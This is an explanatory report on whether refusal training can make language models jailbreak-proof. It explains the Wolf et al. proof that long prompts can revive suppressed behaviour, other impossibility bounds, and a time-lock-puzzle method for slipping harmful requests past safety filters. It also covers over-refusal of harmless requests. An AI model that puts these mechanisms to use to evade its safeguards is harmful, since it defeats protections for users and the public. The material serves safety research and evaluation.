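# Whether refusal training has a ceiling, and whether every language model can be jailbroken

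## What refusal training does and what a ceiling would mean

According to press accounts cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), US officials insisted in June 2026 that the AI company Anthropic give its language model Fable 5 guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic had already written in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it suspected no developer could currently offer perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

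Refusal training teaches a language model to turn down harmful requests, such as requests for malware or help with a weapon. People keep finding inputs, called jailbreaks, that get a trained model to answer anyway. Researchers disagree about whether more of the same training can eliminate jailbreaks, whether that would take a different kind of training, or whether some jailbreaks must remain. Part of the disagreement arises because people use the word "ceiling" for at least four separate claims.

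### From base model to an assistant that refuses

Every chatbot starts as a base model, a neural network that has learned only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. Early base models had no built-in way to follow instructions, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A base model given a question may continue with an answer or with four more similar questions, since both patterns are common in its training text. It also has no settled habit of refusing.

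Developers then continue training the model to imitate examples of the behaviour they want, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts, write or select a good response to each, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make that response more probable. To train refusals, they might pair a request for a forged doctor's note to get out of work with the response "I can't write a false medical note, but I can help you ask your manager for a day off."

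Training of this kind minimises a quantity called cross-entropy loss. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing over-refusal, the loss comes to this, averaged over all the pairs in the data:

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the target response, yₜ is its token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token of the refusal adds about 4.6 to the loss if the model assigns it a probability of 1%, and about 0.1 if the model assigns it 90%. Each training step changes the weights slightly to lower the total loss.

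The training data mix ordinary prompts and answers with harmful prompts and refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a mix with roughly 5% refusal pairs is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. But the loss covers only the prompts in the data. The model's response to a prompt unlike any of them depends on how well it generalises, and an attacker can search for such prompts.

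Imitation shows the model only good responses, while preference training also gives it a bad response to compare with each good one. For the doctor's-note prompt, the developer would supply the refusal as the chosen response and the forged note as the rejected one, and training would make the refusal more probable relative to the forged note. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares the two methods on three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, starting from the base model each time. It also includes a version of imitation in which the model writes out its reasoning before deciding whether to refuse. All of these methods are refusal training when the target or chosen response is a refusal.

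Another method trains a reward model to predict, as a score, how human raters judge the language model's responses. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score as high as possible on average. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) points out that the goal is now to produce any response the reward model scores highly, rather than to match a body of text. Training by imitation often comes first because the raters' judgements are of little use until the model produces at least some decent responses.

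OpenAI followed this order for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations by hired labellers, then collected rankings of the model's outputs and applied reinforcement learning. Human evaluators preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The trained models also produced less toxic text. The evaluators compared responses to prompts from labellers and from users of OpenAI's service, so their preferences are evidence about ordinary use but provide little evidence about how the models behave under attack.

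### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety measures were meant to prevent. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal jailbreaks, each of which is a single method that works across a wide range of harmful requests to the same system. The difference matters most to an attacker whose project has many steps, because a narrow jailbreak may help with one step and leave the attacker to start again at the next. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreak severity therefore gives points for breadth, and further points if the method takes little effort to use or is easy to find.

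The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests on which an attack gets the forbidden output. The rate means little unless the researcher also states the attack and the number of attempts allowed per request, since a hundred attempts will succeed at least as often as one.

The measured success rate of an attack also depends on who decides what counts as a success. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. It used the same panel of five judge models to re-examine every apparent success against all three, and counted a success only if at least four judges agreed. Software that searches for stock phrases is less reliable because it misses some refusals by fine-tuned models, and how many it misses varies with the model's style. If a study counts everything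 that is not a recognised refusal as a successful attack, each missed refusal raises the rate. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) therefore used a language model as judge in an experiment on whether fine-tuning a model on school mathematics weakens its refusals.

A low success rate for well-known attacks is weak evidence of robustness, because the developer may have trained the model on those attacks. An adaptive attack is a harder test because the attacker designs it with knowledge of the defence.

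The opposite error is over-refusal, refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A model trained on the doctor's-note pair might also refuse to say what a genuine note has to contain. Researchers test for this with harmless prompts, many of them worded to look harmful. The mathematics experiment used 350 harmless prompts alongside its 420 harmful ones, which makes it possible to identify a model that scores well only because it refuses everything.

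Over-refusal is also hard to judge. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes an automatic judge that correctly told refusals from answers in 98% of 120 validation examples. On responses to harmless prompts that looked harmful, its agreement with human annotators was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). A second judge, built for such responses, reached 0.81. A small difference in over-refusal between two models could therefore come from the choice of judge.

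Refusal training is also only one of the safeguards a user encounters. A safety classifier is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and can block them without changing the trained model's weights. Anthropic lists its classifiers separately from model safety training, alongside access controls and offline monitoring. In June 2026 the company released one underlying model as two products: Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and is for general use, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is for a small number of partners.

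When a classifier blocks a request before the model responds, nobody learns whether the model would have refused. Adding a classifier can make a system much harder to jailbreak without any change to the model, so a test of the whole system cannot show on its own how much refusal training has improved. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the classifier, which leaves refusal training as the only safeguard.

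### Four claims in one word

The strongest claim, which this report calls the existence ceiling, is that some input will always jailbreak a model, however much safety fine-tuning it receives. Researchers have proved a version of this claim, but the proof depends heavily on its assumptions. The demand that nobody be able to bypass Fable 5's guardrails amounts to a demand that the model have no such ceiling. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that the model came back on July 1 after federal agencies had asked for further fixes. Anthropic was still writing then that full robustness is "probably impossible" for any AI model.

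Refusal training has a ceiling if more training of the same kind eventually stops lowering the attack success rate. Experiments can test this directly, but only for the attacks and training method they use. When one kind of training stops lowering the rate, another kind may lower it further.

The cost ceiling holds if an attack's cost rises more slowly than the defender's. Suppose that each doubling of the training budget makes a working jailbreak 10% more expensive to find. The developer would then need to spend about 150 times as much to double the attacker's cost. "Ceiling" is a loose word for this, since the attacker's cost has no upper limit. Anthropic said it aimed for jailbreaks of Fable 5 to be either narrow or, if universal, very expensive to produce. A developer can reach that goal even if the existence ceiling is real. The two costs are also not quite comparable, because the developer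 pays for training once and gets protection against every attacker, while an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can share it for free.

Finally, there may be an over-refusal ceiling, beyond which a developer can make a model more robust only by refusing more harmless requests. Classifiers have this trade-off. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, which it calls a "safety margin", and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch in order to miss fewer harmful requests. A developer can adjust a classifier's threshold this way at any time. Refusal training may not have the same trade-off, since better training might teach the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

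An invented example shows how the four differ. Four developers each double their spending on refusal training, from $1 million to $2 million. Each still has a model that some prompt can jailbreak, and each would see the same pattern if it doubled its spending a few more times.

| Developer | Attack success with $100 to spend per request | Typical cost of a forbidden answer | Harmless requests refused | Ceilings that hold |
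| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% → 1% | $1,000 → $10,000 | 2% → 2% | Existence |
| B | 10% → 9% | $1,000 → $1,100 | 2% → 2% | Existence, cost |
| C | 10% → 10% | $1,000 → $1,000 | 2% → 2% | Existence, training, cost |
| D | 10% → 1% | $1,000 → $10,000 | 2% → 12% | Existence, over-refusal |

Developer A has little to worry about. If the pattern continues until A has spent $64 million, a forbidden answer will cost $1 billion to extract. A successful prompt will still exist, and a proof of its existence would still be correct, but nobody will pay that much for an answer worth $50,000. Developer B is making progress that a researcher could measure and publish, but it costs so much that it is nearly worthless. D has matched A's robustness by refusing one harmless request in eight. One such result would not establish an over-refusal ceiling, which also requires that no other mix of refusal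 training data would have made D as robust with fewer such refusals.

Some of the claims imply others. C's attack success rate has stuck at 10%, so successful inputs must exist, and if the rate is stuck at every attack budget, C's extra spending adds nothing to the attacker's cost. These implications do not hold in reverse. Successful inputs can exist without a plateau, as in A's case. A program that refuses every message trivially escapes the existence ceiling because no input can jailbreak it, but it is useless, so the existence claim is only interesting for models that still do useful work.

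Real tests also show that jailbreaks can become much harder to find without disappearing. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests leading models and their safeguards. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. But the expert time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two leading systems released six months apart. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended areas, and AISI says progress elsewhere has been uneven. The 40-fold rise also covers only the attacker's side of the cost ceiling, because AISI gives no figure for what the developers spent. And because the comparison is between whole systems, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from refusal training.

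## The proof that a suppressed behaviour can be prompted back

A mathematical argument supports the existence ceiling, the claim that some input will always jailbreak a model. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024, first posted in 2023), Wolf, Wies and colleagues proved that if training makes a behaviour very rare without removing it, a long enough prompt can bring it back. The proof covers any behaviour that can be scored as good or bad, including answering requests that the developer wants the model to refuse. It applies whether the developer suppressed the behaviour by refusal training or another method.

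The proof needs little mathematics beyond Bayes' rule. It depends mainly on one of its assumptions, that part of the model behaves badly whatever text comes before.

### A model as two writers

Wolf and colleagues start with a function B that scores any sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on one kind of behaviour, such as politeness. They assume that every sentence has a correct score. A model's score after a given prompt is the average of B over the sentences it might write next.

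Before it sees any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible text. The proof assumes that this probability is a weighted sum of two parts:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The model can be pictured as two writers, a rude one (P₋) and a courteous one (P₊). One of them writes each whole document, the rude writer with probability α and the courteous writer otherwise. The motivation is that a base model learns to imitate text from many sources, some of them ill-behaved, so it should resemble a mixture of those sources. In this picture, safety fine-tuning makes α very small.

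The proof requires the rude writer to stay rude after every possible prompt, so that P₋'s average score never rises above some negative number γ. It also requires the two writers to remain distinguishable, however many sentences the rude writer has already produced. The test uses the natural logarithm of the probability P₋ gives the rude writer's next sentence divided by the probability P₊ gives it. The average of this quantity, called a Kullback–Leibler divergence, must always exceed a fixed number β. At β = 0.5, a typical sentence from the rude writer is about 1.65 times as probable under P₋ as under P₊.

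### How each sentence shifts the weight

Suppose that α is 1%, so the odds of the rude writer start at 1 to 99. The prompt opens with a sentence that the rude writer is three times as likely to write as the courteous writer, which raises the odds to 3 to 99. Four more such sentences each triple the odds, bringing them to 243 to 99, so the model continues the document as the rude writer 71% of the time.

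In general, the odds on P₋ after a prompt x are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(x)/P₊(x)

This formula does not depend on how the network computes its probabilities. A model's probability for a continuation equals its probability for the prompt and continuation together, divided by its probability for the prompt. If the model's probabilities for whole texts form a mixture, its probabilities for continuations must follow that mixture with these new weights.

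Let x be a prompt sampled from P₋. Each sentence adds more than β, on average, to the logarithm of P₋(x)/P₊(x), so a prompt of |x| sentences adds more than β|x| on average. At least one prompt of that length must match or exceed the average, and for that prompt the ratio is greater than exp(β|x|). An attacker can therefore raise the odds on P₋ as high as they like by using a longer prompt.

The result is easiest to use for a yes-or-no behaviour. Let B be 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, and suppose that P₋ never gives a good response. The share of good responses then cannot exceed the weight that remains on P₊, even if P₊ is always good. This gives the bound

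expected share of good responses < 1 / (1 + exp(β|x| − log(1/α)))

The two terms in the exponent cancel when |x| = log(1/α)/β, and at that length the bound is one half. If β = 0.5 and α is one in a million, log(1/α) is 13.8 and the length is 27.6 sentences, or 28 in practice. If α is one in a trillion, the length is about 55 sentences. The table shows the bound for some example prompt lengths.

| Prompt length in sentences | Most good responses possible, α = one in a million | Most good responses possible, α = one in a trillion |
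| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.9999% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 99.99% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 97.8% | almost 100% |
| 30 | 23.4% | 99.9997% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 99.95% |
| 50 | 0.001% | 93.3% |
| 60 | under 0.001% | 8.6% |

The change is sudden. If the bound were exact, the less suppressed model would give about one bad response in 550 at 15 sentences, and almost every response would be bad at 40. A tester who stopped at 15 might well call the model robust.

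For scores between −1 and +1, Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt of (1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any positive ε. With α at one in a million, β at 0.5 and ε at 0.1, that is 35 sentences. Under an additional assumption that limits how much the evidence can vary from prompt to prompt, they also prove that most sufficiently long texts sampled from P₋ will work. So the attacker needs a way to produce text like P₋'s, but doesn't have to find one rare string.

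### What the required length means for developer and attacker

The prompt length that the proof guarantees will be enough grows only with the logarithm of how much the behaviour is suppressed. At β = 0.5, halving α adds 1.4 sentences to that length, and making the behaviour a million times rarer adds 28.

This does not establish the cost ceiling, where more spending by the defender adds very little to the attacker's cost. It would if α fell slowly as training increased and the attacker's cost were proportional to the length of the prompt, but the theorem establishes neither. Sending sixty sentences costs almost nothing, but finding out which sixty to send may be expensive. The theorem also does not relate α to the training budget, so a millionfold reduction in α might be cheap for the developer.

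The length is also an upper limit on what the attacker needs. The proof does not rule out shorter prompts that work, so a developer cannot use it to certify that a model is safe against prompts of fewer than 28 sentences.

The guarantee is of no use if the prompt it requires is longer than the model or its operator accepts. If an operator allows ten sentences per conversation and β = 0.5, the bound no longer guarantees even odds once α falls below one in 148, which is easy to achieve. But a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 100,000 tokens holds about 5,000 sentences of 20 tokens each, and α would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁰⁸⁶ before the guaranteed prompt no longer fitted. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limits on prompt length could in theory serve as guardrails, but a strict limit would also stop a user from asking about a twenty-page contract. *On the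 Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) treats this restriction as a problem for ordinary use, because there may be tasks that no permitted prompt can get the model to perform.

A length limit also doesn't reduce the chance of a bad response to zero. For the more suppressed model in the table, there is a 40-sentence prompt with at least about a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting a bad response. That may be enough for an attacker who can send the prompt many times.

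Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three common defences or settings, and in each the attacker needs more text but still succeeds. A system prompt, the instructions an operator places ahead of the user's text, counts as evidence for the courteous writer. The attacker has to outweigh that evidence, so the prompt length that guarantees success grows roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. Using the values the researchers estimated for one behaviour, a ten-sentence system prompt would add about 20 sentences. This extension needs stricter assumptions about how P₊ and P₋ differ.

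In a conversation, the model's own polite replies have the same effect, since each becomes part of the text the model conditions on. The third case is an operator who samples several responses and shows only the best-scoring one. The attack then works only if every sampled response is bad. But choosing the best of 100 adds only log(100)/β to the length that guarantees success, or about nine sentences at β = 0.5.

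### The experiments, and the claim about human feedback

Nobody knows how to extract P₋ and P₊ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues built substitutes from Llama 2 13B chat, an open model that Meta trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They fine-tuned a copy on statements displaying an unwanted attitude to serve as P₋, and used the original chat model as P₊. The main text reports results for agreeableness, and an appendix covers anti-immigration views.

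For agreeableness, they estimated β at about 20, which means a typical sentence from the bad copy is e²⁰ (nearly 500 million) times as probable under that copy as under the chat model. The number is probably so large because the copy was trained on a few hundred short statements and wrote a narrow kind of text. For anti-immigration views, the estimate was about half as high. Across the experiments on the chat model, estimates ranged from 5 to 20 for β and from 18 to 30 for log(1/α), which puts α between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. With these values, reaching even odds takes between one and six sentences, far fewer than in the illustrative table.

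Next they tested the mechanism. If a chat model contains a component like the bad copy, its predictions should move closer to that copy's as both read more bad text. In theory, the gap between them is at most roughly log(1/α) − β|x| at first, then levels off near zero. The measured gap shrank, and a straight line fitted to the first few sentences implied a changeover after about three sentences.

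The researchers then took ten passages of bad text, sampled 32 responses from the chat model after each successive sentence, and labelled the responses by hand. The share of good responses fell after about as many sentences as the fitted line had implied. Adding an instruction to behave well delayed the fall by about one sentence.

These results fit the theory, but they are a fairly easy test of it. The behaviours are attitudes, which a model can express in one sentence, and the researchers labelled each response by its first sentence alone. Working malware, by contrast, requires hundreds of correct lines. Wolf and colleagues say one could extend the theory to longer outputs by scoring paragraphs instead of sentences, which would change the values of α and β.

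The format of the prompts also mattered. To estimate β, the researchers chose a format in which the chat model kept resisting, so that the model could stand in for P₊. To test the mechanism, they used another format, in which the model gave in. This is consistent with the theory if α and β differ between the two formats, but then those values describe a model together with a style of prompt, so a developer could not measure them once and apply them to every attack.

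The paper also claims that reinforcement learning from human feedback may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring back. When Wolf and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base model, Llama 2 13B, they estimated a β of 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. Perhaps training the chat model to avoid bad text also made bad text more distinct from everything else it wrote.

An increase in β could cancel the benefit of the training. If training reduces α from one in a million to one in a trillion while β doubles from 0.5 to 1, reaching even odds still takes 28 sentences. If β instead rises fivefold, to 2.5, it takes about 11 sentences, and the guaranteed prompt is shorter than before training.

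The evidence for this is thin, as it comes from two behaviours and one pair of models. The base model was also prompted in the plain format and the chat model in the format that had made it misbehave, so the difference in β could come partly from the format. The base model gave way sooner, producing some bad responses after a single sentence, when the chat model still produced only good ones. Wolf and colleagues leave the claim as a conjecture.

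### Why a nonzero probability is not enough

The theorem requires a bad component with a fixed weight. A language model's final step gives every token a probability above zero, so every bad text has some probability, but that probability can be tiny and does not guarantee such a component. The theorem therefore does not necessarily apply to every language model.

For example, suppose that P₋ always writes bad sentences. Since P contains P₋ with weight α, the unprompted model must have a probability of at least α of writing a run of bad sentences of any length. Now take a model whose sentences don't depend on the context and are each bad with probability 1%. Its probability of writing ten bad sentences in a row is 10⁻²⁰, and for a hundred it is 10⁻²⁰⁰, so no positive α is small enough for every length. This model can always produce a bad sentence, but no prompt makes one more likely.

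The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected to an early version of the paper on related grounds. The abstract appeared to claim that prompts could bring out any behaviour with a nonzero probability, which Shah thought could not be true in general. Shah's counterexample was a model that sometimes produces a bad sentence at the start of a text but never later. No prompt can bring out that behaviour, because anything the model writes after a prompt is no longer at the start of the text.

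The counterexample violates the paper's definitions, which require the bad component to remain bad after every prompt. Shah's bad component becomes harmless after the first sentence. Shah accepted the correction but was still unimpressed. If bad behaviour is always possible, and an attacker can always supply more evidence for it, then of course the attacker can make it probable. On this view, the theorem is valid, but its premises already contain nearly everything interesting in its conclusion. Wolf and colleagues' 2024 abstract limits the claim to what holds "within the limits of this framework".

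Another participant in that exchange argued that the result depends mainly on the mixture assumption, and used the context-ignoring model as an illustration. The same person partly defended the paper for putting a common informal explanation of jailbreaks into mathematical form and making its assumptions clear. In that explanation, a chatbot contains several characters, and a prompt can persuade it that it is playing a bad one. This defence seems fair. Shah's objection does not refute the implication that a model with a persistent bad component is vulnerable, however rarely that component shows itself. It remains an open question whether safety fine-tuning leaves such a component behind.

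The assumptions are also stronger than an attacker needs. Suppose a model that has started behaving badly has a 5% chance of returning to good behaviour at each sentence. Only 0.6% of bad runs would last another 100 sentences, so the model has no component that stays bad indefinitely. But the sentence right after a bad passage would still be bad 95% of the time. If training raised the chance of recovery to 99%, that figure would fall to 1%. A developer can therefore make a prompt less effective by teaching the model to recover, without making bad behaviour any rarer at the start of a text.

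### Whether real models behave like mixtures

The closest evidence comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task or a way of responding from examples in its prompt. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted a similar formula to models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Their formula has a prior weight for each task (the counterpart of α) and separate terms for how well the model knows the task and how quickly it learns from examples.

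They used it to compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning had lowered the prior weight on harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the weight still rose until it levelled off, as it did in the base model. We would expect this if the training had reduced α and left P₋ unchanged.

But Arora and colleagues also found that formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted about equally well, so they do not claim that language models are Bayesian learners. In their experiments on small models trained from scratch on artificial data, light fine-tuning on one of five data sources mostly changed the prior weights, while preference training also changed what the models had learned about the sources themselves. Training can therefore alter more than the weight α, and a theorem that holds P₋ fixed while α shrinks may describe some training methods better than others.

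In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested how fast evidence accumulates. They gave chat models examples of answers that fitted an unwanted persona, such as a narcissist, and measured the probability that the next yes-or-no answer would fit it too. For Llama 3.1 8B, a formula based on two competing concepts predicted held-out results across five personas with an average correlation of 0.98. As the number of examples grew, the probability rose slowly, then suddenly, then flattened, in a curve much like the yes-or-no bound turned upside down.

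However, each new example counted for less than the one before, whereas the main theorem assumes that every sentence adds at least β. Wolf and colleagues show in an appendix that the proof still works if the evidence per sentence shrinks as a power of the prompt's length, provided that it does not shrink too fast. The required length changes considerably, though. If the first sentence adds 0.5 and the evidence shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sentence's position, the fourth sentence adds 0.25 and the hundredth adds 0.05. Reaching even odds then takes about 210 sentences when α is one in a million and about 800 when it is one in a trillion. Suppression is therefore more useful to the developer, because squaring α quadruples the required length instead of doubling it.

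Bigelow and colleagues chose personas that they expected the models to pick up within 128 examples, so their results cannot show that every suppressed behaviour comes back. They also fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, so individual prompts may do much better or worse than it predicts.

There is also evidence against the Bayesian picture. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. If such a learner is given 50 flips of a biased coin and then generates further flips itself, those flips contain no new information, so on average its prediction should not change. Several models, including Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, mostly passed this test when they generated 25 flips, but their predictions drifted more often over 100. With numbers drawn from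 a bell curve, most of the models failed even over short runs.

The results from Falck and colleagues do not refute the theorem. They tested for mixtures of sources that generate each item independently and in the same way, but the reweighting formula holds for any mixture of text distributions, including one whose components change as a text goes on. Their results do count against the simple account, in which each writer has a fixed manner and the model accurately adds up the evidence. However, the datasets were small and artificial, and we can't infer from coin flips how a model would treat a long run of rude or dangerous text.

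As further evidence, Wolf and colleagues report that a simple classifier reading the internal state of Llama 7B could tell statements of desired and undesired behaviour apart with about 95% accuracy, averaged over 100 behaviours. A model that represents the difference so clearly could use it to continue bad text with more bad text, or equally to recognise bad text and refuse, so we can't tell from this finding which component survives training.

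### What fixed weights leave out

In slides accompanying the paper, Wolf and colleagues state the result for a language model with "frozen weights", meaning one that does not change while people use it. They suggest that activation steering might remedy the weakness. Steering adds a chosen vector to the network's internal activations while it runs, to push its output towards or away from a behaviour.

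Steering with a constant vector probably would not be enough, because a longer prompt could still overcome it. In the experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, steering within a moderate range had an effect close to adding a constant to the log-odds on the persona, which is also the effect of lowering α. At β = 0.5, steering that reduced those odds a millionfold would add 28 sentences to the prompt an attacker needs, as would training that lowered α by the same factor.

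A safety classifier can do more, even if its own weights never change. Suppose it reliably blocks the response whenever a conversation contains a long enough run of bad text. The model may still have a persistent bad component, but the whole system does not, because the user receives a refusal after every such run, so the theorem does not apply to the system. An attacker would have to find text that moves the model towards bad behaviour without triggering the classifier, and the proof does not show that such text exists.

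Developers can also retrain a model after they discover a jailbreak. If the new model still contains a persistent bad component, the theorem guarantees that some prompt works on it too, but the old prompt may no longer work, and the attacker may not find a new one before the next round of training.

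## Other impossibility proofs and what they leave open

The proof by Wolf and colleagues assumes that the model has a component that behaves badly after every prompt. Three later papers drop this assumption, but their conclusions depend just as heavily on the assumptions they make instead.

### Harmful answers left over from pretraining

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) trace jailbreaks to what a model learns before any safety training. They split a prompt into a concept (its subject matter) and a query (the wording around it). In "Tell me how to bake a cake", baking a cake is the concept. They let an attacker change the query but not the concept. They assume that the concept alone determines which responses are possible, and that the wording only affects how likely each one is.

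Their first theorem is about base models. If a base model closely matches its training data on average, it should also match the data on harmful subjects, and so give harmful answers when someone asks directly. But the model's errors might be concentrated in those subjects, so the bound divides the average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the share of prompts that are harmful. The paper cites a Meta estimate that 0.2% of Llama 2's training documents were harmful, which the researchers consider far too low. At 0.2%, the bound is uninformative unless the average error is below 0.2%. With a billion parameters and ten billion distinct prompts, both within the range the paper considers, the statistical part of the error alone is about 22%. The theorem therefore adds little to the observation that base models produce harmful text.

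The second theorem covers models after preference training. For one harmful concept, the model gives each possible response a probability. The possible lists of these probabilities form a triangle if there are three responses, and a higher-dimensional version of a triangle, called a simplex, if there are more. The harmful zone is the part of the simplex where the harmful responses have a total probability of at least p. The threshold p should be small, since an attacker needs only about 1/p attempts to get a harmful response.

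Each trained model is a point in this simplex, and the attacker can move the point a limited distance by rewording the prompt. The model is safe only if its point is too far from the harmful zone for the attacker to move it there. The proof gives the share of the simplex that is that far away. Suppose there are 100 possible responses, 20 of them harmful, and p is 10%. Then only about 0.2% of the simplex is safe, even if the attacker can't move the point.

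Training doesn't pick points at random, so the theorem includes a factor γ, the most that training favours any safe point over a random choice. In simplified form,

chance that a jailbreak exists ≥ 1 − γ × (safe share of the simplex)

If γ is 10 in the example, the chance is at least 98%. If γ is 1,000, the right-hand side is negative, so the bound is useless. The theorem puts no limit on γ, and refusal training is meant to make it enormous. A model doesn't need many different refusals to do this, because it can give one stock refusal 99.9% of the time, however many harmful responses remain on the list. This weakens Su and colleagues' argument that alignment is hard because harmful responses outnumber any set of safe responses that people could write.

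The paper also assumes, without proving it, that rewording a prompt can shift the model's output. So it supports the existence ceiling only if training leaves harmful responses possible, doesn't concentrate the output strongly on safe ones, and leaves the output sensitive to wording.

More useful is the paper's explanation of why harmful responses remain available. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The best solution under that penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

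(its probability under the starting model) × exp(reward / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a refusal and a harmful answer start out equally likely, the refusal earns 1 more unit of reward, and λ is 0.1. The refusal ends up about 22,000 times as likely, but the harmful answer never quite disappears.

The researchers propose changing the penalty only for harmful prompts. For these prompts, training would keep the model's responses close to the starting model's responses to a safer version of the prompt, which adds an instruction to follow ethical standards. In theory, this removes any response that the starting model would never give to the safer version. A real network gives every response some probability, so in practice the change can make such responses rarer but can't eliminate them.

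They tested the idea on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. The table shows attack success rates for two standard sets of harmful requests, averaged over direct requests and ten attacks. The last column shows helpfulness on ordinary tasks, scored out of 10.

| Model | HarmBench | AdvBench (100 requests) | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
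| Before preference training | 44.5% | 40.1% | 6.3 |
| Ordinary DPO | 42.0% | 28.4% | 6.8 |
| Modified DPO | 37.0% | 20.9% | 6.6 |

These results are for the best of four wordings of the added instruction. The worst wording hardly helped, with rates of 41.9% and 29.0%. When the researchers added the instruction to harmless prompts as well, attacks succeeded more often with every wording. The improvement is therefore modest and depends on treating harmful prompts differently from harmless ones. It is also slight evidence that one kind of preference training can go further where another stops.

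### Filters that cannot keep up with the model

A safety classifier that blocks conversations once they turn bad can put a system outside the scope of Wolf and colleagues' theorem. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such classifiers, which they call filters, also have limits.

In their setting, an input filter reads each prompt and accepts or rejects it. Its designers may query the model while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights. It must also accept nearly all innocent prompts, since otherwise it could be perfectly safe by rejecting everything.

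The main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method for locking a message quickly but making it slow to open. In a version from 1996, the solver must square a number t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. Cryptographers believe that extra processors don't speed this up. The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because they made n by multiplying two secret primes. If t is a billion and n has about 600 digits, the solver needs a billion steps and the maker needs a few thousand.

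In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and disguises the result as an innocent prompt. The model has time to open the puzzle, but the filter does not, and without opening it the filter can't distinguish the disguised prompt from a real innocent one. If δ is the largest difference that a filter this fast can detect, then

share of disguised prompts accepted ≥ share of innocent prompts accepted − δ

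If δ is negligible, a filter that accepts 95% of innocent prompts must also accept about 95% of the disguised ones. It can block more disguised prompts only by rejecting more innocent ones.

The paper has other theorems that cover stronger filters, but they require more help from the model.

| Theorem | Filters it covers | Does the model cooperate with the attacker? | Cryptographic assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
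| Input filters, main result | Only those much faster than the model | No | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Input filters, secret key | Any efficient filter, even one more powerful than the model | Yes, the two share a secret key | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Input filters, public key | Any efficient filter, even one more powerful than the model | Yes, the attacker uses the model's public key and the model holds the secret one | Public-key encryption exists |
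| Output filters | Any efficient filter, even one that runs longer than the model | No shared key, but the model hides harm in its output | Time-lock puzzles exist |

The output-filter theorem also assumes that nobody can quickly tell whether an output is harmful. The researchers give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain clients. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

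Even the main theorem relies on an unusual model, which Ball and colleagues construct to look for a hidden puzzle in each prompt, solve it and obey the request inside. They prove that such a model can exist, not that any company's trained model behaves this way, and they concede that it may be contrived. In the conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), they argue that an outside body without access to the weights needs a filter that works for every possible model, so one counterexample is enough to rule it out. This is a good argument against certifying a model by its filter alone when the weights are unavailable. It is a weaker argument for a developer who has the weights and can test what the model does with encoded text.

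Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as true of any filter-based system, which the proof doesn't support. A fast filter may work well for a given model.

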